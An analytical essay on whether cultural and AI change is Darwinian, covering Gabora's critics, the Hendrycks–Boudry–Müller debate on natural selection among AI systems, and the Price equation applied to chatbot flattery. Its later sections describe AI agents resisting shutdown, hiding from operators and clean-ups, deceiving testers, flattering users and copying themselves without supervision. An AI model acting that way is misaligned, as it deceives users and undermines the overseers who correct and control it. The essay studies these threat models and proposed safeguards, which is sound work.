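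Gabora is right that arrow makers' mistakes explain invention poorly. But the Grants predicted the finches' beaks quite well without explaining where large beaks first came from. Her objection about randomness does not apply to the sharecropping contracts, where selection decides the outcome even though every change that learners make runs towards one of two fixed values.

### What Darwin believed

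Darwin believed that organisms could inherit acquired traits, which fits poorly with Gabora's account of the puzzle Darwin solved. According to Koonin and Wolf, the first edition of *On the Origin of Species* treated such inheritance as a minor cause of change, and later editions gave it more weight.

The apparent reason was a problem Darwin couldn't solve, which Koonin and Wolf call "Jenkin's nightmare". Many people then thought that offspring blend their parents' traits. A finch with an extra 4 mm of beak, mating with an ordinary bird, would have chicks with an extra 2 mm and grandchildren with an extra 1 mm, so the advantage would fade before selection could spread it. Inheritance of acquired traits could avoid this problem, because the same surroundings could change many birds in the same direction at once.

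Zachar and colleagues go further and say that the puzzle "never existed". Gabora partly answers this in her 2008 paper. She says that biologists have since given the theory a precise mathematical form, and that this form requires her conditions, whatever the theory meant in Darwin's time. That makes Darwin's opinions irrelevant, but it exposes her to a different objection. Henrich and Boyd use the Price equation, which has one term for selection and another for differences between parents and offspring, and the equation holds however large either term is.

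Zachar and colleagues also point out that Lamarck knew that not all changes during a lifetime are useful. If children inherited every acquired change, they would inherit lost hair and teeth along with the blacksmith's arms, so something has to favour the useful changes. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *Why we need a generalized Darwinism*, hold that a complete explanation always needs Darwinian principles, even where acquired traits pass to offspring. Gabora's alternative for culture is human judgement, since people can often tell a good change from a bad one before they pass it on. Both views may be correct. Natural selection among our ancestors probably did a great deal to shape a potter's judgement, but we don't need selection among cups to explain why she added a handle.

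### Bacteria that inherit immunity

Selection and the inheritance of acquired traits do not exclude each other, since bacteria show both. With the CRISPR-Cas system, bacteria store fragments of viral DNA and pass the resulting immunity to their descendants. The cell makes RNA copies of the fragments, which guide cutting proteins to matching viral DNA.

About a third of the bacterial and archaeal genomes sequenced by 2009 contained this system, which Koonin and Wolf count as genuinely Lamarckian. They also count some gene swapping as genuinely Lamarckian, such as when a bacterium survives an antibiotic by taking up a resistance gene from its surroundings. They see a continuum from random mutation to directed change, and think selection can act anywhere along it.

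Acquired change and selection can work together. Suppose a virus attacks a million bacteria, one in a thousand stores a fragment of the virus and becomes immune, and the rest die. Acquired change raises the immune share from zero to 0.1%, and selection then raises it to 100%. Selection accounts for nearly all of the increase, but it could not have raised the share if no bacteria had stored fragments.

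Gabora classifies such cases differently. Her chapter *The Creative Process of Cultural Evolution* (2017) lists gene swapping under communal exchange, along with culture and the earliest life. In *Epigenetic and Cultural Evolution are non-Darwinian*, she does much the same for heritable epigenetic change, which alters how genes work without altering the DNA sequence. But a gene that arrives by communal exchange can still spread because its carriers survive, as she accepts elsewhere. And since Gabora and Steel reserve "acquired" for changes outside the genome, a stored viral fragment apparently wouldn't count as acquired, although it is the clearest known record of an experience that a parent passes to its offspring.

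In her 2013 reply, Gabora quotes Koonin's view that selection is "not quantitatively dominant" in the evolution of genomes. This gives her only limited support, because one of the other forces is random drift, which doesn't produce adaptations. Koonin and Wolf's remark that strictly Lamarckian mechanisms "hardly constitute the mainstream of genome evolution" could support her better. The bacteria show that selection can coexist with the inheritance of acquired traits, but not how much selection would explain in a population where nearly all change came from such inheritance.

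### What counts as the genotype

Some critics doubt that cultural inheritance is Lamarckian. In *Dismantling Lamarckism*, Hodgson and Knudsen count inheritance as Lamarckian only if an acquired trait enters the genotype, their term for the instructions passed to the next generation. Hodgson uses the same test elsewhere.

Suppose a baker leaves her dough to rise for too long and likes the bread. If she changes her written recipe and her apprentice works from it, an acquired change has entered the instructions, but not if he only tastes the bread and works out his own method. If we treat the recipe itself as the thing that evolves, however, the new line in it is a mutation, which Gabora and Steel don't count as acquired change. How much acquired change a bakery passes on therefore depends on what we treat as the thing that evolves.

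Gabora says there is no line to draw, because a recipe makes bread and not another recipe. She also says that by "inherited" she means only "passed on". This is a reasonable way to avoid Hodgson and Knudsen's objection, since her argument needs changes to persist, as the longer rising time does, but doesn't need the word "Lamarckian".

In *Is cultural evolution Lamarckian* (2007), the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner separates the inheritance of acquired traits from directed change and from what she calls transformational evolution. A school class gets taller through transformational change, because each child grows, whereas the finches' beaks got larger through variational change, because the birds with small beaks died. Kronfeldner argues that a system can be variational even if its members inherit acquired traits and change in useful directions. Buskes (2013) likewise concludes that neither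 feature stops cultural evolution from being essentially Darwinian.

This is logically correct, so the absence of selection can't be inferred directly from inherited learning. But Kronfeldner assumes that culture is variational, which Gabora denies. Her "transformation of all" is the kind of change seen in the school class. Logic can't settle how far a given cultural change resembles the class rather than the finches.

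### The comment on Self-Other Reorganisation

Zachar and colleagues object that Gabora and Steel's 2021 model takes improvement for granted, and they also compare it to an epidemic. In the standard SIR model, people are susceptible, infected or recovered. Zachar and colleagues say that without recovery, the spread of infections looks just like the spread of products among Gabora and Steel's entities, and that nobody would call a series of infections evolution.

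They also simulated the model and reproduced Gabora and Steel's result that faster sharing leads to more complex products. But when they added decay and imperfect copying, useful changes no longer accumulated.

Gabora and Steel reply that the simulation contains no RAFs, the self-sustaining networks central to their theory. They expect a RAF to become harder to damage as it grows, and a simulation without RAFs can't show that. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to their own urn model, so we can't learn from either model whether such networks keep useful parts and lose harmful ones.

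Zachar and colleagues also argue that real autocatalytic networks would grow, divide and compete, which would bring selection back. Gabora and Steel see no basis for calling this inevitable and leave it to their critics to prove. They never claimed that Self-Other Reorganisation lasts forever, so a later return of selection would not contradict them. Still, anyone applying their model to a real population would need to show that competition there is weak, because the model deliberately leaves competition out.

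Zachar and colleagues also call the argument circular. They say that Gabora and Steel proved that evolution can occur without selection by redefining "evolution" so that it doesn't involve selection. Gabora and Steel answer that they gave their definition in the first sentence of their paper. Their reply mostly avoids the word "evolution", and this doesn't weaken their argument.

### The word "selection" and the amounts behind it

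Much of the rest of the dispute is also about what words mean. In 2013 Gabora agreed that people select one brand of peanut butter over another. She doesn't call this natural selection, because the brands aren't instructions for building things that copy themselves. The process could qualify under Lewontin's conditions if makers imitate the brands that sell. Gabora and Steel allow that there is "a sense in which" their own process involves variation and selection, since a person could respond to a remark in many ways and the circumstances bring out one of them. They add that people don't normally mean this by the words, and they are right, because a response that never happens can't leave successors.

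The behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle (2017) draws a more useful distinction in *Hanging On To The Edges*. He describes cultural evolutionary thinking as the study of how individual learning and thought affect whole societies over time, and cultural Darwinism as the narrower view that culture changes by a Darwinian process. Gabora rejects cultural Darwinism, but her work clearly belongs to the broader field.

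The factual disagreement is about how much of the change comes from selection, and Henrich and Boyd's model of arrow makers can be used to calculate this. If learners typically improved on what they copy by 5 units, instead of losing 5, and β were still 1, average skill would rise by about 5.6 units per generation even if everybody copied at random. Copying the best of 1,000 makers adds β ln *N*, or about 6.9 units, so selection would still account for more than half of the total. If learners typically improved by 100 units, selection would account for only about 6%.

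Gabora wrote in 2008 that inherited acquired traits allow change "orders of magnitude faster" than natural selection does. For the arrow makers, two orders of magnitude would mean a typical improvement of about 690 units per generation, while the learners' attempts differ by only one or two units. Almost every apprentice would have to far surpass the best maker of the previous generation. That could happen for a while in a new technology, but it is unlikely to happen in a craft that people have practised for centuries.

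## The dispute over natural selection among AI systems

Gabora thinks that inherited learning leaves selection with little to explain about culture, but some of the researchers who fear natural selection among AI systems think that inherited learning would make it work faster. Their main critics accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but doubt that we can infer much from this about how the systems will behave.

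### Competition and selfish traits

Most of the debate goes back to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), in which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety concludes that AI systems will meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. He expects agents to vary because companies, armies and private users will want them for different jobs, and he expects people to copy or imitate some agents more than others. He calls the heredity condition "retention" and says that earlier systems need only influence later ones in some way. Even a model trained from scratch meets this condition, because developers reuse designs, datasets and training environments that worked before. Retention also covers acquired traits, since one of his examples is an agent that imitates an earlier agent's behaviour.

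He then argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps a system's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother is then readier to mate, and a gene that made lions care for every cub would soon die out. He imagines two AI agents, one that is easy to switch off and another that is so involved in a company's daily work that nobody dares to switch it off. The second agent will probably still be running next year, and later agents will probably resemble it.

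Competition between companies pushes in the same direction. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so a firm that uses the first agent may do better. Firms that stop checking their agents' decisions will move faster than firms that check. Developers can also release new versions far faster than animals such as lions can breed, so a small advantage could add up quickly. Animals sometimes help relatives, or others who can return the favour, but Hendrycks doubts that either kind of help would protect people, who may have little to offer an advanced AI.

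Hendrycks uses "selfish" so broadly that the word can cover an AI that takes over a job and leaves somebody unemployed, or software that people find hard to stop using. In that sense, selection will almost certainly produce selfish AI. The forecast is alarming because it includes AI that deceives its owners and seeks power, but selection is much less certain to produce that.

The low bar for retention causes a bigger problem. In an appendix, Hendrycks states the conditions more precisely, following Godfrey-Smith, and requires variation to be "retained without developmental bias". Roughly, offspring must not differ from their parents in a consistent direction. But developers who train a new version to be less selfish create such a difference.

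Lewontin's conditions in their loose form can hold while the trait that selection favours becomes rarer. Suppose half of all agents resist being switched off and leave 20% more successors than the others. Selection alone would raise their share from 50% to about 55%. If developers then train this resistance out of 30% of the successors that would have had it, the share falls to about 38%.

Hendrycks replies that developers have less freedom than they appear to, because they mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive. He therefore sees little point in separating artificial selection, where people choose, from natural selection. In his view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection, though how strong that selection is remains uncertain.

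### Breeders and ecosystems

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels keep the distinction that Hendrycks drops. In April 2026 they published *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS). Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith popularised the idea of a major transition, a reorganisation of life that creates new forms of heredity and new kinds of individual. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years.

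In what Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario nobody does, and whatever spreads best becomes common. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes their examples of each. In AutoML-Zero, a breeder case, researchers evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations, and some of the central ideas of machine learning re-emerged. In Tierra, an ecosystem that Tom Ray designed more than thirty years ago, programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Ray set no goal for them, but parasites appeared that avoided the work of copying by exploiting their neighbours. The neighbours evolved resistance, and then parasites of the parasites appeared.

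Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that some current research is slowly moving towards the ecosystem end. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model rewrite it and tests the result. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, objects that people chose the tests. He has the stronger argument here, because an agent in the archive that became good at hiding from its operators would benefit only if hiding also raised its test scores.

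They accept that the breeder scenario is less likely to end in catastrophe, but they don't consider it safe. Breeding cows for milk didn't make them better at escaping, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might help the systems deceive people or escape.

Incomplete control is also dangerous because it can favour the systems that evade it. Suppose 1,000 unauthorised copies of an agent are running on the internet, and ten of them can hide from searches. A clean-up that deletes 99% of the rest leaves about ten ordinary copies and all ten that hide, raising the share that can hide from 1% to about half. Antibiotics produce resistant bacteria in the same way. The main recommendation of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* is therefore centralised human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete".

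But agents that survive the sweep matter much less if they can't copy themselves, because they stay hidden without multiplying. The argument from antibiotics is therefore strong for the ecosystem scenario and much weaker for the breeder scenario, where people do all the copying. It still applies there in one respect, because if developers discard every candidate model they catch misbehaving, the remaining models will include any that misbehave undetected.

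The proposed safeguards correspond to parts of the evolutionary process. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to restrict replication, treat model variants as genetic material, and change selection pressures so that they don't favour deception. In practice, a person would have to approve any step an AI system takes to deploy or host itself. Reviewers would check where modified versions came from, and routine testing would put deceptive systems at a disadvantage. The researchers also propose licences, staged releases and audits.

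### Inherited learning as an accelerator

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect AI to evolve faster than living things, partly because it can inherit acquired traits. According to The Brighter Side of News, they use "Lamarckian inheritance" to mean writing learned improvements back into a heritable form. Developers could keep such improvements in adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. They could also merge several models into one, or start a new model from an old one's weights.

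AI systems can also change faster by borrowing components. A language model can draw on large libraries of public code, and it may be able to work out which new functions would help it survive or replicate. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this to a bacterium that picks up a resistance gene from another lineage, and to cancer, which takes over developmental programs already in the body's genome. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that AI systems could also improve themselves by design, without waiting for a helpful mutation to arise by chance.

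This claim and the conclusion Gabora draws from the same fact conflict less than they seem to. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask how fast AI will change, while Gabora asks how much of that change selection causes. Inherited learning could easily speed up the change and reduce the share of it that selection causes.

Inheriting learned traits could also give natural selection more variation to act on. Suppose 100 office agents learn on the job and save what they learn for their successors. If all of them get better at expense reports, the next generation will be better too, without any selection. But suppose one agent learns to copy itself onto a spare server, and its copies inherit that ability. Its descendants may soon outnumber all the others. Selection would then have spread what one agent learned, much as it spreads acquired immunity among bacteria.

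Whether faster change makes AI more selfish therefore depends on what the systems learn. As long as people decide which agents to copy, and pay for expense reports, the first kind of learning will probably be much more common.

### Godfrey-Smith's Darwinian spaces

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the main reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich concede that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions. The conditions don't specify where variation comes from or what does the selecting, so they hold even if engineers direct both. Boudry and Friederich therefore side with Lewontin against Gabora, whose definition of selection requires random variation. But they think meeting the conditions tells us very little.

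They take their alternative from Godfrey-Smith, who pictures evolving populations as points in a "Darwinian space". Each dimension is a feature that a population can have to a greater or lesser degree. One is how faithfully parents pass on their traits. Another is how smooth the "fitness landscape" is, meaning whether a small change in design usually makes only a small change in success. A third is how much success depends on an individual's own qualities, as opposed to luck or circumstances. Finches would sit near the corner where he puts the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution. Slime moulds, which have no clear divide between generations, are further away. So are empires, which can grow at different rates without having offspring in any clear sense.

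One of the dimensions is how far a population separates reproductive cells from the rest of the body, which treats the Weismann barrier as a matter of degree. A lineage without the protected inheritance that Gabora requires has less of this separation, but may still be quite Darwinian in other respects.

Hendrycks's favourite example, the history of web browsers, shows how the scheme works. Internet Explorer's spread depended only partly on its quality, because Microsoft prevented users from removing it. When it fell behind, Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome, a rival's browser. By Godfrey-Smith's standards, this history is less Darwinian than the evolution of finches' beaks, although users' choices clearly influenced it a great deal.

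Boudry and Friederich expect change in AI to be far from Darwinian, partly because developers share innovations. If one company's agent gains a useful skill and every rival's agent has it a month later, the skill gives customers no reason to switch. It has spread without any agent leaving more successors than another. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry treat the same kind of borrowing as speeding up evolution. Both views can be right, because borrowing weakens selection among whole systems but allows selection among their parts. Code that many developers copy can spread whatever happens to the systems that first carried it, much as a resistance gene can spread among bacteria.

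Developers also make large changes all at once, whereas selection builds up complicated traits in small steps, each of which depends on offspring resembling their parents. If a company replaces its model with one of a completely new design, the old model's success is a poor guide to the new one's habits. Hendrycks would rightly point out that the company probably reuses its datasets and training environments, but only some traits pass that way. A faulty scoring rule would produce the same fault again, but a habit that the old model's agents had written into their notes would disappear unless somebody kept the notes.

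Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important difference. Aircraft designers who understand some physics reject most of the bad designs on paper instead of building a thousand random shapes to see which ones fly, so fewer bad designs are left for selection to eliminate. People also deliberately choose which systems to keep, and Boudry and Friederich consider this the more consequential kind of foresight. Even if the variation is random, a breeder who decides which variants reproduce can take the population in a direction that blind selection would never favour.

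Boudry and Friederich give good reasons to distrust a simple analogy with wild animals, but we can't use their scheme to estimate how much of the change in AI behaviour is due to selection. They don't measure how far AI has moved along any of the scheme's dimensions, or explain how to combine the dimensions into a forecast.

### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich's main evidence that selection needn't favour selfishness is dogs. Many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. This process meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it produced nearly the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. They say he uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that AI systems will undergo selection, then draws a conclusion that holds only when the selection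 is blind.

Boudry and Friederich think that talk of selfish replicators is useful mainly when no person chooses which ones get copied. Even a dog bred for obedience carries what biologists metaphorically call selfish genes. We could say that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate people into breeding more spaniels by giving the dogs floppy ears, but Boudry and Friederich argue that this adds nothing, since we already know that people like floppy ears.

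Boudry and Friederich count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems meet this test, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. House cats only partly meet it, because most of them choose their own mates. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) give reason to dispute the test in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, pointing out that domestic species arose from a wider range of interactions than human control, and that existing definitions don't reliably separate them from other species. This does little harm to Boudry and Friederich's argument about AI, which requires only that people who control reproduction can favour the traits they want, whether or not we call that domestication.

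They don't claim that domesticated AI would be safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army that selected AI systems for lethality would get lethal systems that humans fully controlled.

They say an AI system would "go feral" if it began to copy itself without supervision. They agree with Hendrycks that many generations of competition among such systems could produce AI that resists being switched off and strives for dominance. But they add that feral AI might not evolve blindly, because a sufficiently intelligent system might plan its own successors. If it did, its plans would matter more than competition between variants. Harris has built a mathematical model of such planning.

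This makes the process less Darwinian but no less dangerous. A system with the goal of spreading and knowledge of how to do it could equip its successors to spread in one generation, while blind selection might take thousands. Boudry and Friederich's conclusion is only about natural selection, and they accept that AI could cause a catastrophe in other ways.

### Markets as breeders

If Hendrycks is right that competition dictates what developers choose, then developers, who are the breeders in the domestication analogy, have little real power. Boudry and Friederich respond that other dangerous technologies have become safer despite competition. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 led to costly legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy.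 Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would weaken its standards.

Hendrycks also uses aviation as an example, and says deaths on US commercial flights fell 95% in twenty years. He draws a different lesson from it, that governments should regulate AI in a similar way, and before accidents happen instead of after. Both sides agree that competition can favour safety if the rules and the customers favour it, but they disagree about how likely that is for AI.

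Boudry and Friederich admit that AI differs from reactors and aircraft. Regulators know the main ways a reactor can fail, whereas general-purpose AI can fail in a great many ways. Engineers also understand aircraft much better than they understand neural networks. Boudry and Friederich reply to this last point that plant and animal breeders managed for centuries without understanding genes, though they mention that some of those breeders ended up with poisonous potatoes.

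The potato example fits the history of AI fairly well. Nobody selected for poison, and it did not help the potatoes spread. It came unnoticed with traits that people wanted, somewhat as goblins came with a playful style. Breeding in ignorance seems more likely to produce such accidents than a steady growth of selfishness. In a market, customers will penalize only the faults they notice. Passengers can see a crash, but a company may not notice that its agent has made itself hard to replace.

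### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

The April paper included an answer to Boudry and Friederich. Boudry responded in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, published in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and in a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. In the letter, he agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but called the April paper's "assessment of how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime" overstated. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered him in July in *Reply to Boudry*.

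One point of dispute is who does the selecting. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry objected that domestication suggests a single breeder, whereas anybody can download and modify a model whose weights are public. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for engagement, and criminals for the ability to attack. Boudry replies that domestication can involve many breeders. Thousands of people with different tastes bred dogs in many directions, and he argues that a similar variety of users should make it less likely that all AI turns out alike. If somebody breeds a harmful system, he argues, the harm comes from that person's aims, as it does when a tobacco company designs an addictive cigarette.

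Boudry is right that this isn't blind selection, but users share some tastes even though they differ in others. Most people like to hear that they are right, and Boudry describes current AI as obedient to the point of sycophancy. A preference shared by millions of people could give nearly every lineage the same flaw without anyone intending it. Anyone forecasting which traits will spread needs to know about such preferences, whether or not we call the process blind.

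Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear that by selecting for intelligence we lose the advantage that keeps us in control. Boudry points to chess programs, which have far surpassed grandmasters but are no harder to control than they used to be. He says that a desire for self-preservation must either come from a programmer or evolve over thousands of generations of blind selection.

That leaves out training, which gave OpenAI's models a habit of talking about goblins within a few versions, though nobody programmed them to. A chess program is also a poor comparison for an agent that can read email and run code, because a chess program can only choose moves. Training could accidentally produce a tendency to self-preservation in one generation, with no selection among models. This would be a problem for Boudry's reassurance, but it wouldn't support Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's theory, because evolution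 would have played no part.

Boudry comes close to this view himself. He thinks that when language models appear to deceive or blackmail people, they are mostly continuing a story as their training text suggests. *Instrumental succession* goes further and likens the first stage of a model's training to Lamarckian inheritance, because the model takes on habits that people acquired and wrote down. Boudry and Friederich had also argued that it is circular to explain selfish AI by supposing that systems hide selfish motives from their breeders, because this assumes the systems are already selfish. A Darwinian explanation needs deceptive systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations. Boudry sees the reverse, since companies respond to deception by retraining their models.

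Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives a system leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training. They add that a system could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation. This is a sensible answer about danger, but they concede most of what Boudry said about causes, because on their account deception comes before uncontrolled evolution.

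They also doubt that people can tell which traits they are selecting for. As AI systems grow more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare disasters. If an agent does something catastrophic once in a million tasks, a test of 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it. An agent that performs a million tasks a day would fail about once a day. People can't use retraining to fix a fault they haven't found. Still, the fault needn't become more common with each generation, unless it helps the systems that have it or something in their training keeps producing it.

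Müller and colleagues cite research in which AI systems have already replicated themselves without being explicitly asked to. They say this is not yet a result of evolution, but it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry accepts that AI will plausibly go feral at some point, through accident or malice. He expects something like the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, with docile AI helping to hunt down the feral kind. That comparison may be too comforting, because computer viruses can't reason about the software that hunts them, but it does show that a self-copying program can be a lasting nuisance without being a catastrophe.

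The April paper had also warned of a "Wuhan moment" for AI. Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues say he misread the comparison. They meant that scientists knew before 2020 which routes animal viruses take to reach people, and that stricter rules could have restricted those routes.

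Finally, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, this principle means that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. They go further and say that when society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. The Rio wording doesn't require this, and we can't judge which precautions are worthwhile by looking only at the worst case. They also mention that their intuition agrees with Hendrycks's, but this is weak evidence because they build on his paper. Even so, controls on self-copying seem a small burden compared with the damage they might prevent, and Boudry himself thinks that self-replicating agents should probably be banned outright.

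### Measurable thresholds

Breeder and ecosystem are the ends of a range, and a regulator would need to know when a system has moved too far along it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" to find out. It would look for five things:

- The system can replicate or start new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or other learned changes persist and pass on.
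- It has some way of producing variation, such as rewriting its code or merging models.
- Something favours certain variants, for example test scores, sales or the ability to evade detection.
- It can act on its surroundings through web browsers, cloud services, robots or similar means.

Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. A regulator who assessed only the underlying model's capability would miss such changes. They propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records showing which memories, tools and modified weights each version took from earlier ones. They would also tie release to fixed conditions. For example, an agent could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and its developers would have to be able to revoke it.

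Most of their thresholds are prohibitions. A rule against an agent renting a server by itself, for example, is easy to check. The assessment doesn't measure how strongly selection is acting, so two systems could show all five properties while selection explained most of the change in one and almost none in the other. The lineage records could help by showing whether a trait became common because its carriers left more successors or because systems that had lacked it acquired it.

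### Predictions for inherited learning under human control

Suppose a company lets its agents save what they learn and copies the best agents' memories into the next version, but never lets an agent copy itself. Acquired traits then pass to successors, but people control reproduction.

Hendrycks would expect selfish traits to spread anyway, because the company would copy whatever keeps it ahead of its rivals. Agents that had learned to look useful, or to make themselves hard to remove, would then supply much of the next version's memory. Müller and colleagues would expect less danger than in the wild, but they would expect control to weaken as each version inherited the last one's abilities and tests missed more of what the agents could do. Boudry and Friederich would expect the agents to become more like what the company and its customers want, which might mean helpful, flattering or, if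 the customer is an army, lethal. They see no reason to expect selfishness to build up over generations without the company noticing and acting against it.

If Gabora is right that acquired change overwhelms selection, the agents should end up with whatever habits their work and training teach them, even habits that make the company slightly less likely to copy them.

Much of the disagreement between the first three comes down to two quantities. Let *s* be the advantage that a selfish habit brings, so that agents with the habit leave 1 + *s* times as many successors as agents without it. Let *r* be the fraction of those successors from which the company removes the habit. While the habit is rare, it spreads if

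(1 + *s*)(1 − *r*) > 1.

With the 20% advantage assumed earlier, the company has to remove the habit from about 17% of the successors that would inherit it to stop it from spreading. Hendrycks expects competition to keep *s* high and *r* low. Müller and colleagues give reasons to think that *r* will fall as agents get better at deceiving their testers. Boudry and Friederich expect a high *r* and a probably negative *s*, because customers and regulators don't want selfish agents. The formula leaves out agents that pick up the habit afresh in training, which may be a serious omission, because OpenAI's goblins multiplied with no known advantage.

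## How to separate the effect of selection from the effect of inherited learning

In the early 1970s George Price found an equation that splits any change in a population's average into a selection term and a transmission term. The selection term comes from some variants leaving more successors. The transmission term comes from successors differing from their parents, and it includes inherited learning. The equation also covers habits that successors pick up by themselves.

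### The Price equation

Suppose a company runs equal numbers of two chatbot variants. Each copy of variant A flatters users in 20% of its answers and leaves one successor. Each copy of variant B flatters users in 60% of its answers and leaves three. The average flattery rate starts at 40%. If every successor flatters exactly as often as its parent, the next generation has three chatbots at 60% for every one at 20%, so selection alone raises the average by 10 points, to 50%.

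Suppose the company also trains every successor, lowering its rate of flattery by 15 percentage points. The new chatbots flatter in 5%, 45%, 45% and 45% of their answers, an average of 35%. Flattery has become rarer even though three quarters of the new chatbots descend from the variant that flattered more.

The same reasoning works for any number of variants. For each one, let

- *q* be its share of the population;
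- *w* be its number of successors divided by the population's average number, which is 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B;
- *z* be its trait, here the rate of flattery;
- Δ*z* be the average difference between its successors and itself.

A variant's share of the next generation is *qw*, and its successors have the trait *z* + Δ*z*. Adding up over all variants, the new average is Σ *qw*(*z* + Δ*z*), and the old one was Σ *qz*. Subtracting the old from the new gives

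change in the average = (Σ *qwz* − Σ *qz*) + Σ *qw*Δ*z*.

The part in brackets is the selection term. It changes how common the variants are but leaves their traits alone, and here it is 50 − 40 = +10. The rest is the transmission term, which is −15. Because *w* averages 1, the part in brackets is also what statisticians call the covariance of *w* and *z*, so biologists usually write the equation as

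Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*),

where *z̄* is the average trait and E means an average over the parents.

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes the selection term another way, as the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of success against the trait. The chatbots' rates have a variance of 400, and *w* rises by 1 over a gap of 40 points, so the term is 400 × 1/40 = 10. Because the term is a product, selection stops if the variants are all alike in the trait, or if the trait makes no difference to how many successors they leave.

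The split depends slightly on a convention about which change to count first. If the company had trained only B's successors, and lowered their rate by 20 points, the average would again have fallen to 35%, with terms of +10 and −15. But the training would have lowered the average by only 10 points if B hadn't spread. The Price equation includes the extra 5 points in transmission because it measures the change in traits after the shares have changed. Taking the changes in the opposite order would give +5 and −10. The order makes no difference when training changes every successor by the same amount. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) gives the example of economists, who face a similar choice when they divide a pay gap between two groups into a part due to education and a part due to how well education pays.

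### Fisher's theorem and the limits of selection

The trait in the equation can be anything measurable, including the number of successors itself. Call that number *f*. If successors match their parents in this as well, the transmission term is zero, and the equation reduces to

change in average *f* = variance of *f* / average *f*.

A variance can't be negative, so average success can't fall. For the two chatbots, the variance is 1 and the average is 2, so the average number of successors rises from 2 to 2.5. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives this result as a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930.

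As Frank explains, Fisher's theorem describes only the part of the change in average fitness that comes from genes becoming more or less common while their average effects stay fixed. It does not imply that evolution makes populations ever fitter, and Fisher complained in 1941 that he had never written about the evolution of average fitness. If users grew tired of flattery, both chatbots might leave fewer successors next year without contradicting the theorem.

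Selection also has less effect as variation shrinks. If each A keeps leaving one successor and each B three, and nobody retrains them, the average rate of flattery rises by 10 percentage points in the first generation, 6 in the second and fewer than 3 in the third. It can never pass 60%, B's rate, because selection can only make existing variants more common. Training can move the average beyond any parent's rate.

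### A single lineage

Companies often replace one main model with the next, with no competing models inside the company. Suppose a chatbot flatters in 60% of its answers, and training lowers the rate to 45% in its only successor. With one parent, *w* is 1 and nothing varies, so the selection term is zero and the whole 15-point drop comes from transmission.

Such a lineage can still be unsafe or unstable without selection. A trait can change in any direction, including one that makes the systems less useful, and the lineage will continue as long as somebody keeps replacing each model with its successor. The increase in goblins from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was also due to transmission, if we count the models as the population.

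Psychologists have studied inherited learning without selection in transmission-chain experiments. For example, one person hears a story and retells it, the next person hears only the retelling, and so on. Every version has exactly one successor, so no version can outcompete another. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, reviews experiments in which such chains nevertheless produced regular grammar, familiar musical rhythms and other features that look designed. People forget, simplify and regularise in similar ways, so the small changes add up.

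### When a forecast from selection alone fails

A forecaster who knows how the variants behave and how many successors each leaves can calculate the selection term. A forecast based only on that term is off by exactly the transmission term. It has the wrong direction if transmission opposes selection and is larger. For the two chatbots, that happens when training removes more than 10 points.

| Case | Selection term | Transmission term | Forecast from selection alone | Actual average |
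|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successors match parents | +10 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
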